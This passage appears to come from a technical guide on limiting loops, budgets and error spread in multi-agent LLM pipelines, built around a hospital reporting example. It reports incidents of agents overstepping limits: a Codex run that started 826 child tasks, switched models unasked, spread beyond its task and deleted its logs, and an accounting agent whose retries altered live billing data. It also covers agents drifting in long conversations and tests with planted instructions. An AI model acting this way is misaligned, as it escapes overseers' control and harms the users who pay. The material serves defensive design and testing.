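L3M, Amazon's software for running agents, avoids that problem by dividing the budget before the agents start. Eisenach and colleagues call the budget *fuel* and count it in model calls. A person sets the original agent's fuel, and any agent that starts another must lend the new agent some of its own fuel.

Suppose an agent has 100 calls and starts three children with 30 each, keeping 10 for itself. If it then tries to start a fourth child with 20, L3M refuses. The three children can work in parallel without checking a common counter, because each can use only the calls it received. A child can lend from its own 30 calls but can't create more. If a child needs at least one call to do anything, the 100 calls also limit the number of working agents, whatever the shape of the tree.

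Eisenach and colleagues proved a version of this rule in the proof language Lean. If a parent with limit L lends amounts c₁, c₂ and so on in one batch, and has a left afterwards, then

c₁ + c₂ + … + a ≤ L

In the example, 30 + 30 + 30 + 10 = 100. The proof covers one batch of loans, not an entire run. When a child finishes, its loan returns to the parent, which can lend again. A proof for the whole run would have to show, among other things, that calls a child has used never return with the loan. Otherwise a parent could keep starting new children forever.

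Permission to start agents is separate from fuel, and has three levels:

- *Off* means the agent cannot start others.
- *Drive* lets it start children only for the duration of one call. L3M retires them when that call returns.
- *Persist* also permits children that continue afterwards.

A child agent never receives more permission than its parent had. If a parent requests more, L3M refuses the request rather than silently reducing it. Retiring an agent also retires all its descendants, so a person who stops a runaway agent doesn't have to find the agents it started.

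L3M has separate rules for loops that start with messages or timers. An agent can have small programs that respond to incoming mail automatically, but L3M never sends an automatic reply to a reply, or from an agent to itself, so two automatic responders can't keep answering each other. Two models can still exchange messages they compose themselves until their fuel runs out.

An agent that needs to wait can set a *vigil*, a condition that L3M checks. The agent's model runs again only when the condition becomes true, which avoids the constant polling that Relux Works saw in Codex. Each vigil has a limited number of wake-ups, and a model can set at most 16 vigils.

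These limits depend on the person who sets them. Eisenach and colleagues note that without a fuel limit, only the provider's bill bounds a session. A call also uses the same amount of fuel whether its prompt is short or enormous. But L3M stores an agent's budget where only its parent or a person can write, so the agent cannot edit it.

### Limits in frameworks and coding agents

Most agent frameworks already include some bound. Hou and colleagues list a maximum number of iterations in LangChain and CrewAI, a recursion limit in LangGraph, termination conditions in AutoGen and a maximum number of turns in OpenAI's Agents SDK, which raises an error when a run exceeds it. LangChain's documentation warns that switching its limit off may cause an infinite loop.

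All 68 failures occurred in projects built with frameworks of this kind. Developers had left out the limits, set them too high to matter or attached them to the wrong part of the loop. Hou and colleagues suggest that frameworks should apply a default budget to the whole feedback path and warn about any cycle it doesn't cover. Until frameworks do this, a builder should write the limit into the project's own code, even when it equals the default, because a default may change with a new version and someone reading the code can't see it.

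Coding agents have been slower to limit a whole tree of agents. According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Rollout Token Budgets* (2026), Codex users could previously set a monthly spending cap, look up prices or choose a cheaper model, but could not set a budget for one session. In August 2026, test releases of version 0.147 introduced a session token budget shared by the main agent and all its subagents. Some tokens can count more than others against the budget. Codex warns the user as the budget runs down, then stops the work in an orderly way.

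### An accounting agent and a $50,000 bill

Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026) describes a runaway agent at a global financial services company. The security firm Mandiant documented the case in *AI risk and resilience* (2026), and Churchill retells it from Pogorelec's news article *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), so the details here are third-hand.

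The agent's job was to resolve discrepancies in an accounting ledger, and it could read and change the company's billing databases directly. When it came across a corrupted empty value, the tool it used to format the record failed, and the agent tried over and over to correct it. With no attacker involved, the agent made more than 15,000 calls to paid services in less than an hour, cost the company about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions.

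These figures imply an average of at most $3.33 a call and at least 250 calls a minute. An agent that waited for each answer could hardly make calls that fast, so many of them probably ran in parallel. A limit on the agent's turns might then have counted a burst of calls as one turn.

The most direct remedy would have been to limit attempts per record and send the record to a person after the third failure. This would have addressed the actual cause, as long as the limit counted that record's failures across the entire run. A shared budget would have been a good backstop. At the average rate, a $500 budget would have run out after about 150 calls, or 36 seconds. A one-hour timeout would never have taken effect, and checking for exact duplicates might have failed if each attempted correction was slightly different.

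Churchill stresses that the check must come before each paid action, because a billing alert arrives after the money is spent. That seems right, but no budget would have fully protected the transactions, because even one wrong change to a live database can do harm. The agent should have been able only to propose corrections for someone else to apply.

### The Codex run with 826 child tasks

The evidence for the other incident is weaker. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs*, reports that on July 10, 2026, a Codex user asked the agent to check the user interface of one product module. The agent started 826 child tasks and switched from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra without asking the user to confirm either step. Its work spread from the interface to login systems, server infrastructure, audits and release preparation. Willison (2026), in *Moonlight & Mayhem*,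 describes Sol Ultra as a mode that "makes aggressive use of sub-agents".

Cross reports an estimated cost of $78,000. The user had no spending cap or alert. The agent deleted most of its logs, so nobody can fully reconstruct what it did. The 147.9 billion tokens recorded for a group of 104 child tasks are also hard to interpret. Even if the other 722 tasks had cost nothing, $78,000 would come to only about 53 cents per million tokens. Most of the tokens may have been repeated context at a reduced price, or the counters may have counted the same tokens more than once.

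Cross blames the lack of a limit on recursion depth or steps. The report doesn't state whether the tasks were nested. If the main agent started all 826 itself, the tree was only one generation deep, and a depth limit would not have helped. A limit of ten children per agent would have prevented this, but not a tree in which each child started ten more.

A shared budget would have worked in either case. At an average of about $94 a task, a $500 budget would have covered roughly five tasks. The budget would have had to be set in money, or give more weight to the expensive model's tokens, because a limit on calls would not have reflected the switch to a different model. The session budget that Vaughan describes has these features, but it was added in version 0.147, and the run used a test release of 0.144.

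A limit on the rate of individual requests would have been less useful. Cross cites the security company Forcepoint, which calls it "denial of wallet" when one ordinary-looking request leads to hundreds of operations, each too small to trigger a limit. The deleted logs also show why a budget record must be out of the agent's reach. An agent that can delete its logs could also delete a count of its spending stored with them.

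### Limits for the hospital

The hospital's graph has no loops, so the office mainly has to bound its retries:

1. Turn off automatic retries in the provider's library and the job scheduler, so that only the orchestrator repeats a call.
2. Allow two attempts per check, with ten minutes for both together. Repeat a call only if the answer is invalid or missing. "Unclear" is a valid answer, and repeating the question until the model chose "yes" or "no" would hide its uncertainty.
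3. Before each call, subtract one from a daily budget of 1,000, which no agent can change. Keep 800 of these for first attempts, so that early failures can't use up the calls that later reports need.
4. After 20 failures in a row, stop all calls and alert an engineer. Engineers call this a *circuit breaker*. The software can then make one test call every few minutes until the service recovers.
5. When a check runs out of attempts, time or budget, mark it "check failed" or "check unfinished" and put the report on the general list.

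With two attempts per check, the system can make at most 1,600 calls a day, and the budget lowers that limit to 1,000. During a complete outage, the circuit breaker would stop the system after about 20 calls, apart from occasional test calls.

The budget assumes about 200 reports a day. If 300 arrive after a flood or a power cut, the office can check at most 250 of them, and an engineer may need to raise the limit. Someone could also use up the budget on purpose by filing hundreds of false reports. The budget would limit how much this costs the hospital, but genuine reports would go unchecked, so the office should also limit how many reports one person can file in a day. Anonymous reporters are harder to limit this way, so the office could give their reports a separate share of the budget to keep them from using up the rest.

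## Stopping errors from reinforcing themselves through shared data

A daily budget limits how many calls the hospital makes, but not how long a wrong answer can go on influencing later ones. A program can run once per report, never call itself and still form a loop, if one run saves something that a later run reads. The output can return by many routes:

| Where an output goes | How it can return |
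|---|---|
| An agent's memory | The software pastes notes from earlier tasks into a new prompt. |
| Shared files | One call saves a summary and another opens it weeks later. |
| A search index | A search for similar reports finds a model's earlier answer. |
| Tickets | A repair ticket quotes the equipment answer, and a new report quotes the ticket. |
| Prompt edits | An engineer adds a past answer to the prompt as an example. |
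| Staff decisions | Staff learn from the model's labels what counts as a "near miss" and word their reports to match. |
| Later training | A developer trains the next model on the stored answers. |

### One wrong category

Suppose the office wants more consistent categories, so an engineer has the software find the three most similar old reports and paste them into the category prompt, each with its stored category. On Monday a report reads: "Bed rail dropped on its own. Patient slid to the floor, not hurt." The right category is "equipment fault", but the call returns "fall", and the software saves that answer as an example for later prompts.

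On Tuesday another ward reports a rail that came loose. The search finds Monday's report, so the category call returns "fall" too, instead of "equipment fault". On Wednesday the search retrieves two wrong precedents for another report about a rail, and by the end of the week all three precedents in such a prompt may be wrong.

The equipment call receives no precedents, so it still returns "yes" and the equipment team still gets the reports. But the monthly counts for each category will show no sign of a problem with bed rails. The router won't mark a conflict, because none of its rows compares "fall" with the equipment answer. Typed outputs don't prevent the error either, since a single permitted word can carry it.

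Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that agents do copy their precedents in this way. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. They tested three agents built on GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, which answered questions about patient records, planned a car's path and identified attacks on a network. Each agent began with a set of examples and followed one of four rules about what to add:

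| What the agent added to its store | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every output | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Outputs that a model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Outputs that matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing for two of the agents and made no real difference for the third. In a rerun of the driving agent, the correct answer replaced each stored output. When the agent stored everything, the gap between the two versions widened over time, which suggests that the decline came from errors in the store and not just from the store's size.

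### Gain

Let the *gain*, g, be the number of new errors that each stored error causes per cycle. In the hospital a cycle is one day. If a wrong precedent appears in four prompts the next day and changes the answer in one of every eight, g is 0.5. One original error then leads on average to g errors in the next cycle, g² in the one after, and so on. If g is below 1, the expected total, including the original, is

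1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g)

This comes to 2 errors at g = 0.5 and 10 at g = 0.9. At g = 1, each original error adds one more every cycle forever. Above g = 1, each cycle adds more errors than the last until something stops the growth, such as a correction or a shortage of similar reports. At g = 1.2, one error becomes about 32 after ten cycles.

The formula assumes that g is constant and that errors act independently. Neither assumption is quite true, since two wrong precedents in one prompt can cause only one new error, but they may influence the model more together than they would separately.

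It also assumes that a stored error affects only the next cycle, and this assumption matters most in practice. If the office never deletes its precedents, each wrong one can cause new errors every day. Even at 0.1 new errors a day per stored error, one error would become about 17 after 30 days. The number of errors that an entry causes over its whole life, not per day, has to stay below 1. If precedents expired after five days, that number would be 0.5 and the expected total would be 2, including the original error.

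### Experiments on errors spreading between agents

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, measured something close to gain. They connected six copies of the model grok-4.3, gave one of them a false answer to a made-up question, and counted how many of its neighbours accepted it. Over 36 questions, an average of 0.667 neighbours accepted the answer when the copy had two neighbours, 1.333 when it had four and 1.667 when it had five. The proportion was a third in each case, so the gain rose only because more agents saw the answer.

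The set-up produced that constant third. Each agent had its own source, with a stated reliability between 74% and 90%, and saw the false answer labelled as 80% reliable. The model always chose the answer with the higher stated reliability, and two of the six sources were below 80%. The experiment therefore shows how exposure multiplies errors, but not how readily a model would accept another agent's mistake.

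On 12 of the questions, the researchers let the error continue to spread. Its initial gain was well above 1, but with five neighbours it reached only a third of the other agents because every agent had already seen it in the first round. Chance also affects how far an error spreads. In simulations of 32 agents, an error reached at least seven of them in 4.6% of runs when the theoretical gain was 0.64, and in only 19.6% when it was 1.20.

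*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) reports a comparable figure for false claims among six agents. The figure was 1.08 without a defence and 0.81 with one that checked claims against outside sources and isolated unreliable agents. If these figures behave like gain, one error would become about seven in total over the study's five rounds without the defence, and about four with it. Getting the figure below 1 matters much more for a data store that lasts for months.

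Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, derived the condition βρ > δ for an error to grow early on. β is the chance that an agent accepts an error from one neighbour in a round, and δ is the chance that it drops an error it has accepted. ρ is the spectral radius of the network, which equals the number of neighbours per agent if every agent has the same number. When all the agents talked to one another, the best fit was β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, so an error would grow even if each agent had only one neighbour. In a one-way chain, ρ is zero because nothing returns to an earlier agent, but an error can still travel to the end.

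They also planted an outdated notice about a data source in six popular agent frameworks. In five of them, including some with a reviewer, every agent came to rely on it. In frameworks where one central agent directs the others, an error that started with the central agent reached every agent, while one that started with a worker reached 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in another.

#### A shared web

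A store that every agent can search may affect the spread of errors more than which agents message each other. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave six agents private memories, the ability to message their neighbours, and access to a small simulated web. One agent promoted a false claim. The other five judged it over ten rounds, and any that accepted it published an article supporting it.

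When the researchers simply asked a model about the claims, it accepted at most 9.1% of them. After ten rounds, the share of honest agents that accepted a claim ranged from 33.7% to 96.0%, depending on the model and how the agents were connected. It averaged 35% for Claude Sonnet 5, 50% for GPT-5.5 and 95% for the older Qwen3-32B. For most models, the connections made little difference to the final share, probably because every agent could search the same web.

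The claims were about invented things that no other page mentioned, so the agents had little direct evidence against them. Still, four Qwen models accepted an average of 82% of the claims that the researchers had classed as impossible.

In another test, the dishonest agent stopped after round five. Five rounds later, acceptance had changed by less than one percentage point. This shows that stored falsehoods can persist after their source stops, but it is weaker evidence that they reinforce themselves. Acceptance also stayed high when the honest agents never published anything, so the original articles and the agents' memories may have been enough to sustain it.

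#### Answers that become more alike

In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) asked models from three companies questions with many reasonable answers, turned some of the answers into articles, and added these to the sources for the next round. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. Without these articles, the answers stayed varied.

One question was about the best streamers on the video site Twitch. At first, ten answers named different people. In each round, an article based on the model's own answer replaced one source, and after five rounds all ten answers named exactly the same people. One streamer who had been in half the original answers was now in all ten, and another who had appeared often was in none. Druck and Smith compare this with *model collapse*, a loss of variety that other researchers found when they trained models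 on their own output.

The study measured the variety of answers, not their accuracy, and less varied answers may be just as good. But in the hospital, less variety could make a faulty store look successful. The engineer wanted consistent answers, and the category call's answers would be perfectly consistent even if it labelled every bed-rail report "fall".

### Agreement that adds no evidence

A nurse who sees three old reports labelled "fall" might take them as three reasons to choose "fall" again. Suppose a precedent is four times as likely to have that label if the label is right. Three independent precedents would favour it by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1. If the second and third came from calls that copied the first, the three together would favour it by only 4 to 1. The errors are correlated, as in the earlier problem, but here the store creates the correlation.

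*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) tested whether discussion between agents adds anything to separate answers. Three agents debated a question after one, two or all of them had read a false passage. For comparison, the researchers took a majority vote over three separate answers from the same model, with the same number of false passages.

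With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the agents' separate answers. On moral questions, debate was 7 to 12 percentage points worse when the agents voted at the end. The misinformed agent was no more persuasive than any other dissenter, but it disagreed more often, so it had more chances to persuade the others.

Debate did help when most of the agents were misinformed, by up to 24 points with a vote. A contaminated store could create this situation by misleading every agent at once. A single sentence warning that the passage might be unreliable needed much less computation than debate. It recovered up to 18 points with a vote and did no significant harm when the passage was true. If the hospital keeps its precedents, it should probably add such a sentence to the category prompt.

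### Agents left to converse

Agents that keep replying to each other can drift from their task as well as repeat errors. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to provoke failures in agents that had email, a chat server and files they could edit, including their own memory and instructions. One researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days. It began with a question about how agents coordinate and turned into a project to design a coordination protocol, which the agents saved as a reusable skill. Flux also scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely.

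The conversation used about 60,000 tokens, or fewer than 7,000 a day, so a spending limit might never have stopped it, though a limit on the number of replies would have. The saved skill is also a concern because an agent may follow it in later, unrelated tasks.

Other attempts ended by themselves. Ash stopped monitoring its files for changes after about three minutes. In another exchange, Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself, but corrected the mistake in about six minutes. These are single cases, so they can't show how often agents drift.

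In an earlier incident, an owner mistook an exchange between agents for an endless one and shut down Flux. A person had been prompting the agents every few messages. Logging what triggered each message would have revealed this.

### Remedies and their costs

**Stores that agents cannot read** are the surest remedy. The hospital's original design already has one, since no call can read the table of answers. But this also prevents the calls from learning from past reports, which could be a large loss for some systems. In Xiong and colleagues' study, storing only correct outputs more than doubled the accuracy of the patient-records agent.

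An intermediate design limits which models can read the store. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which three workers search the web, run code and read files. The workers and an orchestrator model all write to a shared store, but only the orchestrator reads it. With an 8-billion-parameter model in every role, the system solved 23.0% of the tasks in GAIA, a benchmark that requires tools. This matched a single model four times as large that used the tools directly. Summaries from the store kept prompts short, which cut token use by up to 43%.

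The study didn't measure how errors spread. A worker can't read another worker's mistake in the store, but the orchestrator can read it and repeat it in the next worker's instructions. The orchestrator is then in a central position, and in Xie and colleagues' tests, errors reached every agent from that position.

**Provenance marks** record whether a person or a model produced an entry, when, and which precedents were in the prompt. If staff discover Monday's mistake about the bed rail, the software can find every answer that had Monday's report in its prompt, and every answer that relied on those, and rerun them all without the bad precedent. Deleting only Monday's entry would leave the error in Tuesday's.

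Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a similar problem with rules that agents write for themselves. An agent follows a faulty rule and saves a record of what it did, so if someone deletes the rule, the agent may derive it again from the record. The researchers instead had agents keep the records but write new guidance for each task and discard it afterwards. In four comparisons, this raised success rates by 3.3 to 28.0 points compared with saving the guidance. However, they found only statistical associations between old and new faulty rules, and an error can still return through the records.

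Showing a provenance mark to a model may do very little. When Yu and colleagues labelled the original web pages as official, acceptance of false claims fell only from 84.4% to 83.4%. It is better for ordinary software to act on the mark. Xie and colleagues' defence splits each message into claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It sends contradictions back for rewriting, and either flags or checks anything new. This kept a planted error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. The checks take extra searches and model calls, and a false claim that passes them is then used to judge later ones.

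**Excluding machine-written entries** from retrieval would stop the hospital's loop at the search. The software could still find similar old reports, but would paste in only categories that a person had assigned. The cost is a smaller store. Chinthala (2025), in *Bidirectional RAG*, measured this trade-off in a question-answering system built on a small model:

| What the system saved for later searches | Questions with a closely matching document | Citation score | Time per question |
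|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 58% | 32 seconds |
| Answers that passed automatic checks | 41% | 33% | 71 seconds |
| Every answer | 71% | 17% | 54 seconds |

The citation score combines the share of citations that were correct with the share of correct citations that the system included. Saving answers made it easier to find a match, but the match was often the model's own earlier text, and citations got worse even with the checks. One check tested whether the retrieved documents supported the answer, which can't catch an error already in those documents.

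**Expiry dates** limit how many errors an entry can cause. They have to be counted from when a person last confirmed the category, because otherwise a copied answer would get a new expiry date. They work less well for rare events. If the hospital sees a certain kind of fault twice a year, a five-day limit would leave it with no precedents for that fault.

Other deletion rules carry different risks. Xiong and colleagues deleted entries that agents rarely retrieved, which cut the patient-records store from 1,012 entries to 302 without reducing accuracy. But a wrong entry that agents retrieve often would survive this rule. Deleting entries that had led to poor results worked well when the researchers judged results against the correct answers. When a model judged the results instead, this rule lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%.

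Once an error has spread, adding a correction to the shared store may not be enough. When Yu and colleagues added articles refuting the false claims, acceptance of those claims fell from 84.4% to 57.1%. Sending the correction directly to every agent reduced it to 27.8%. The hospital's calls have no memory of their own, so the office can do better by removing the wrong entries.

### How human approval can close the loop

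The office could require a person to confirm each category before the software reuses it. Xiong and colleagues got their best results with this kind of check, but they simulated the reviewer by comparing outputs with the correct answers. A nurse at the hospital would have the model's answer and perhaps several old reports with the same label, but no correct answer to compare them with.

Suppose the gain is 1.5 without review. If staff catch 60% of the wrong categories, it falls to 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, and each original error leads to a total of 2.5 errors. If they catch only 20%, the gain is 1.2 and errors still multiply. Staff need to catch more than a third to keep the gain below 1, and this may get harder over time. After approving 30 bed-rail reports as "fall", a nurse may reasonably assume that the office classifies them that way. The catch rate then drops, and errors that had been dying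 out can start to multiply again.

Approval can also make such an error harder to remove. The entry is now marked as confirmed by a person, so it passes the filter for machine-written entries and gets a new expiry date. A new employee may learn the categories from these approved reports, and an engineer may choose some of them as examples for the prompt.

A confirmation counts as new evidence only if the person giving it chose a category before seeing the model's answer or the precedents. The software would store the entry only if that category matched the model's, and would send mismatches to a second person. At 20 seconds per report, this would take 40 minutes a day for the 120 reports that staff read. If staff read the urgent reports first, the precedents will mostly describe urgent events, so the office should take some precedents from the reports it draws at random.

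It also needs a periodic comparison with fresh human labels. Each month, staff could categorise 200 randomly chosen reports without seeing any earlier labels, which would take a little over three hours at a minute each. If the call is wrong on about 10% of reports, the sample would estimate its error rate to within roughly four percentage points. This would reveal a general decline but could easily miss the problem with bed rails, because if they account for 1% of reports, the sample would include only about two of them. The office could therefore add a few reports from each group that keeps retrieving the same precedents.

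Running the category call without precedents on the same 200 reports would show whether the store helps. The people who label the sample should work from written definitions of the 12 categories, not from old decisions. If the office used last year's approved categories as the standard, the call could get a perfect score by repeating last year's mistakes.

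## Testing whether the limits hold

Suppose an engineer has finished the hospital's pipeline and the head of the safety office must accept or reject it. Four sensible answers in a demonstration are weak evidence that the limits hold, because a pipeline that chained its calls or had no retry limit could produce the same answers when nothing went wrong. The head of the office needs at least one test for each prohibition, with a pass condition that they and the engineer agree on beforehand.

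All the tests need a complete record of the requests that reach a model. The pipeline's own log may have gaps, because the libraries it uses can send requests that the orchestrator never counts. According to Anthropic's *Python SDK* documentation, the company's library for calling its models repeats a request up to twice by default after a timeout or server error. The library also has an optional tool runner that makes a new model request in every round of tool use, and several common tracing tools miss these requests unless the developer adds a line of setup code. Google's Python library retries up to four times, according to Google Cloud's *Retry strategy*.

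Recording requests at a proxy, a small server that every request must pass through to leave the hospital's network, is safer. During a test, the proxy can also return prepared answers instead of contacting a model, which makes runs cheap and repeatable. Before relying on any test, the engineer should break the rule on purpose, for example by pasting the category answer into the harm prompt, and confirm that the test fails.

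### Chaining: comparing the prompts

The chaining test changes one agent's input or answer and looks for any effect on the others:

1. Freeze the clock, the random draws and the staff list, so that nothing else can change a prompt.
2. Run report 117 and save the four prompts that reach the proxy.
3. Run it again, but give the category call a different report.
4. Run it with the original report, but have the proxy return a different category answer.
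5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the other three agents.
6. Process report 118 after each run, in case something carries over.

The pipeline passes if the same calls run every time, the other agents' prompts stay identical character for character, and any retry receives the same prompt as the first attempt. Many systems would fail the retry condition. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) describes agents whose failed attempts stay in their context when they retry, and Asthana and colleagues deliberately add the validation error to the retry prompt.

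Because the answers are typed, the proxy can try all 1,875 combinations for a given report, including invalid and missing answers. The proxy should return a nonsense phrase that is used nowhere else for an invalid answer. If that phrase appears in any prompt the next morning, the graph is missing a route.

Comparing prompts can reveal leaks that don't appear on the screen staff see. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that returned a harmless appointment confirmation after sending another agent the patient's complete medical record. In tests of five models that are now old, private data leaked into the final output in 27.2% of multi-agent runs, and into at least one of the final output, the agents' messages or their shared memory in 68.9%. Checking only final outputs would therefore have missed about three-fifths of the runs that leaked.

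### Merging: tracing each statement to one call

For the merging test, someone takes a day's screens and traces every statement about a report to its source. Each statement must be a quotation from the report, an answer from exactly one call, or a mark produced by a named row of the routing table. Each displayed answer must match the stored one, and an "unclear" that stands for a failed check must be traceable to that check's last attempt.

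The tester then changes one stored answer and reloads the screen. Only that answer and any marks and list placements that the routing table prescribes may change. If the displayed harm answer changes when the tester changes the equipment answer, some code is combining the two.

Errors are harder to trace in a pipeline that chains its agents on purpose, because a wrong final answer could come from any stage. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) studied a pipeline in which a planner proposed an answer, an executor worked on the problem with that answer in view, and a critic reviewed the result. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro filled the roles in eight arrangements and answered 673 multiple-choice questions on programming, logic and standardised exams.

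At each handoff, the software recorded the letter the agent had chosen, and Barrak compared it with the right answer. Turning a wrong answer into a right one counted as a repair, and the reverse counted as a harm. When the final answer was wrong, Barrak blamed the agent that had last turned a right answer into a wrong one, or the planner if every answer had been wrong.

Many errors entered at the planning stage. As planner, GPT-4o answered 40% of the exam questions wrong, compared with 13% for Claude and 7% for Gemini. But later agents often fixed these errors. In the two arrangements where GPT-4o planned, 213 of 526 first answers were wrong but only 84 final ones were, so the executor and critic must have repaired at least 129. Across all the benchmarks, Claude as executor repaired errors in 10.0% of cases and introduced them in 0.25%. As critic, it repaired errors in 3.0% of cases and introduced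 them in 1.9%.

These rates are a rough guide to each model's skill in a role. Gemini had the lowest repair rate as executor, but in two of its three arrangements it followed its own plan, which left few errors to repair. Blaming the planner whenever all three agents fail may also be unfair, because the executor might have failed a hard question even when working alone.

Barrak reports that "accountable" pipelines were up to 36 percentage points more accurate than simple ones. Recording an answer can't make it more accurate, so the improvement probably came from the structured handoffs that the accountable version also used. The best arrangement beat Gemini alone by at most 1.1 points on any benchmark, and accountable pipelines cost two to three times as much as single models.

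The method needs known right answers, so the hospital could use it only on reports that staff have labelled. The hospital's analysis would be simpler, because the category call can't have caused a wrong harm answer.

### Prioritisation: shuffling the inputs

To test whether an undeclared order affects the results, the engineer submits the same 200 reports in 20 different sequences but keeps each report's recorded arrival time. The proxy delays its answers at random so the checks finish in a different order each time. The pipeline passes if every report goes to the same lists, in the same position, with the same marks and number of calls every time. A separate short program should then apply the published ordering rule to the stored answers and produce the same lists.

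A random draw can fail this test even when the code uses the same seed every time. If the code picks the third, eighth and twentieth reports it receives, it will pick different ones when the reports arrive in a different order. Sorting the reports by ID before the draw fixes this.

The order of the options in a prompt can also affect a model's answer. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) asked models what to do after a tool call timed out. When "retry" came first in the list of actions, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 chose it 17 to 27 percentage points less often, though mainly on two of the four tasks. The hospital should shuffle "yes", "no" and "unclear" in the harm instruction and compare the answers.

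Some answers will change even without shuffling. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran agents twice on the same multi-step tasks with nothing changed, and the two runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. A yes/no check should vary much less, but the office still needs a baseline from repeating the unshuffled prompt. If repeating it changes 5 of 200 answers and shuffling it changes 6, there is no sign of an order effect. If shuffling changes 30, the instruction needs more work.

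### Loops: breaking things and counting calls

Natural failures are too rare to test the limits on loops. Asthana and colleagues removed a required field from an output on purpose because waiting for real failures would have taken thousands of runs. The hospital's engineer can have the proxy create these three failures:

- **Invalid answers.** On every second check, the first answer is invalid. With 200 reports, the pipeline should make 800 first attempts and 200 retries, then stop at its daily budget of 1,000. A 201st report should cause no calls and still reach the general list.
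- **A complete outage.** Every request fails. The circuit breaker should stop the pipeline after 20 requests, apart from occasional test calls.
- **A failing tool.** The personnel system returns an empty staff list. The software should mark the staff-name check as failed without calling the model.

The outage needs its own test because Anthropic's library retries after connection and server errors, but not after an answer that breaks the hospital's schema. A pipeline could therefore pass the test that uses invalid answers even if the library's retries were still on.

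The empty staff list is easy to miss because the lookup appears to succeed. Kraishan injected faults into the tools of six models and found that agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. Asking them to check each result made no difference. In *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026), retries raised the weakest agent's success on some timeout faults from 30% to 100%, but its success with out-of-date data stayed at 30–40%. Ordinary code should therefore check whether the staff list is empty or out-of-date.

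The tester also has to confirm that each fault occurred, since otherwise a test could pass simply because nothing went wrong. Two of Kraishan's four fault types took effect in only 71% and 74% of trials, because the agent didn't always call the affected tool. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes software that sits between an agent and its tools, injects faults on a repeatable schedule and logs each one. A setting that changes nothing lets testers check that the software itself doesn't disturb the agent. To compare two versions of a pipeline, testers can give both the same schedule of faults, as in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026).

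### Proofs about code and samples of behaviour

Some of these checks amount to proofs about a particular version of the code. For example, the exhaustive test of the routing table proves that every combination of answers puts the report on a list. If the graph is complete and has no path from one agent's answers to another's prompt, noninterference holds for every report. The prompt comparison covers only the reports that the engineer tried, but it helps show that the graph matches the software.

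The office can only sample the model's behaviour. Suppose testers add an instruction to each of 300 reports and none of the answers change. If p is the chance that such an instruction works, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

When no violations occur, a common shortcut for finding the upper limit on the violation rate is to divide 3 by the number of trials. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would therefore take about 3,000 trials without a violation. If one of the 300 instructions had worked, the upper limit would be about 1.6%.

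The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the testers used 30 reports ten times each, and each report gave the same result every time, they would have only 30 independent trials and an upper limit of about 9.5%. Kraishan's 1,920 trials used only 24 tasks, so the analysis treated trials of the same task as related. The test reports should also resemble the ones the office will receive, because results from nurses' reports are weak evidence about visitors' reports.

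Running 300 trials without a failure doesn't show how well the pipeline resists an attacker who adapts. If one wording in 10,000 works, 300 random wordings have about a 3% chance of including one that works. But an attacker doesn't choose at random and, once a wording works, can reuse it every day. The office should test planted instructions, but its decision to accept the pipeline should depend mainly on limits that hold even when an instruction succeeds.

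### Agentproof and Agent Audit

Software can automate part of the inspection. Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, present a tool that extracts a workflow graph from projects built with four agent frameworks. It checks six properties:

1. The workflow can reach every exit.
2. Every step it can reach leads to some exit.
3. No step except an exit is a dead end.
4. Every arrow out of a routing step has a condition.
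5. The graph includes a person. A stricter option requires every path to a sensitive tool to pass through one.
6. Every tool step names its tools.

When a check fails, Agentproof shows a path that leads to the fault. It also accepts rules about the order of events, such as "a human review must follow a drafted email". It can check these rules against every path in the graph before launch, or monitor events during use and warn, block, halt or escalate if a rule is broken.

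Xavier and colleagues prove that if a graph passes a structural check, the property being checked holds on every path through the graph. The proof assumes that their tool, Agentproof, extracted the graph correctly and that the graph doesn't change during a run. In 27 small test cases, Agentproof found every step and arrow, but in LangGraph projects it recognised human steps only if their names contained "human". It found structural defects in 5 of 18 example workflows, and found no human step in 10 of the 18. The researchers wrote these workflows and included typical defects, so the results don't show how common such defects are.

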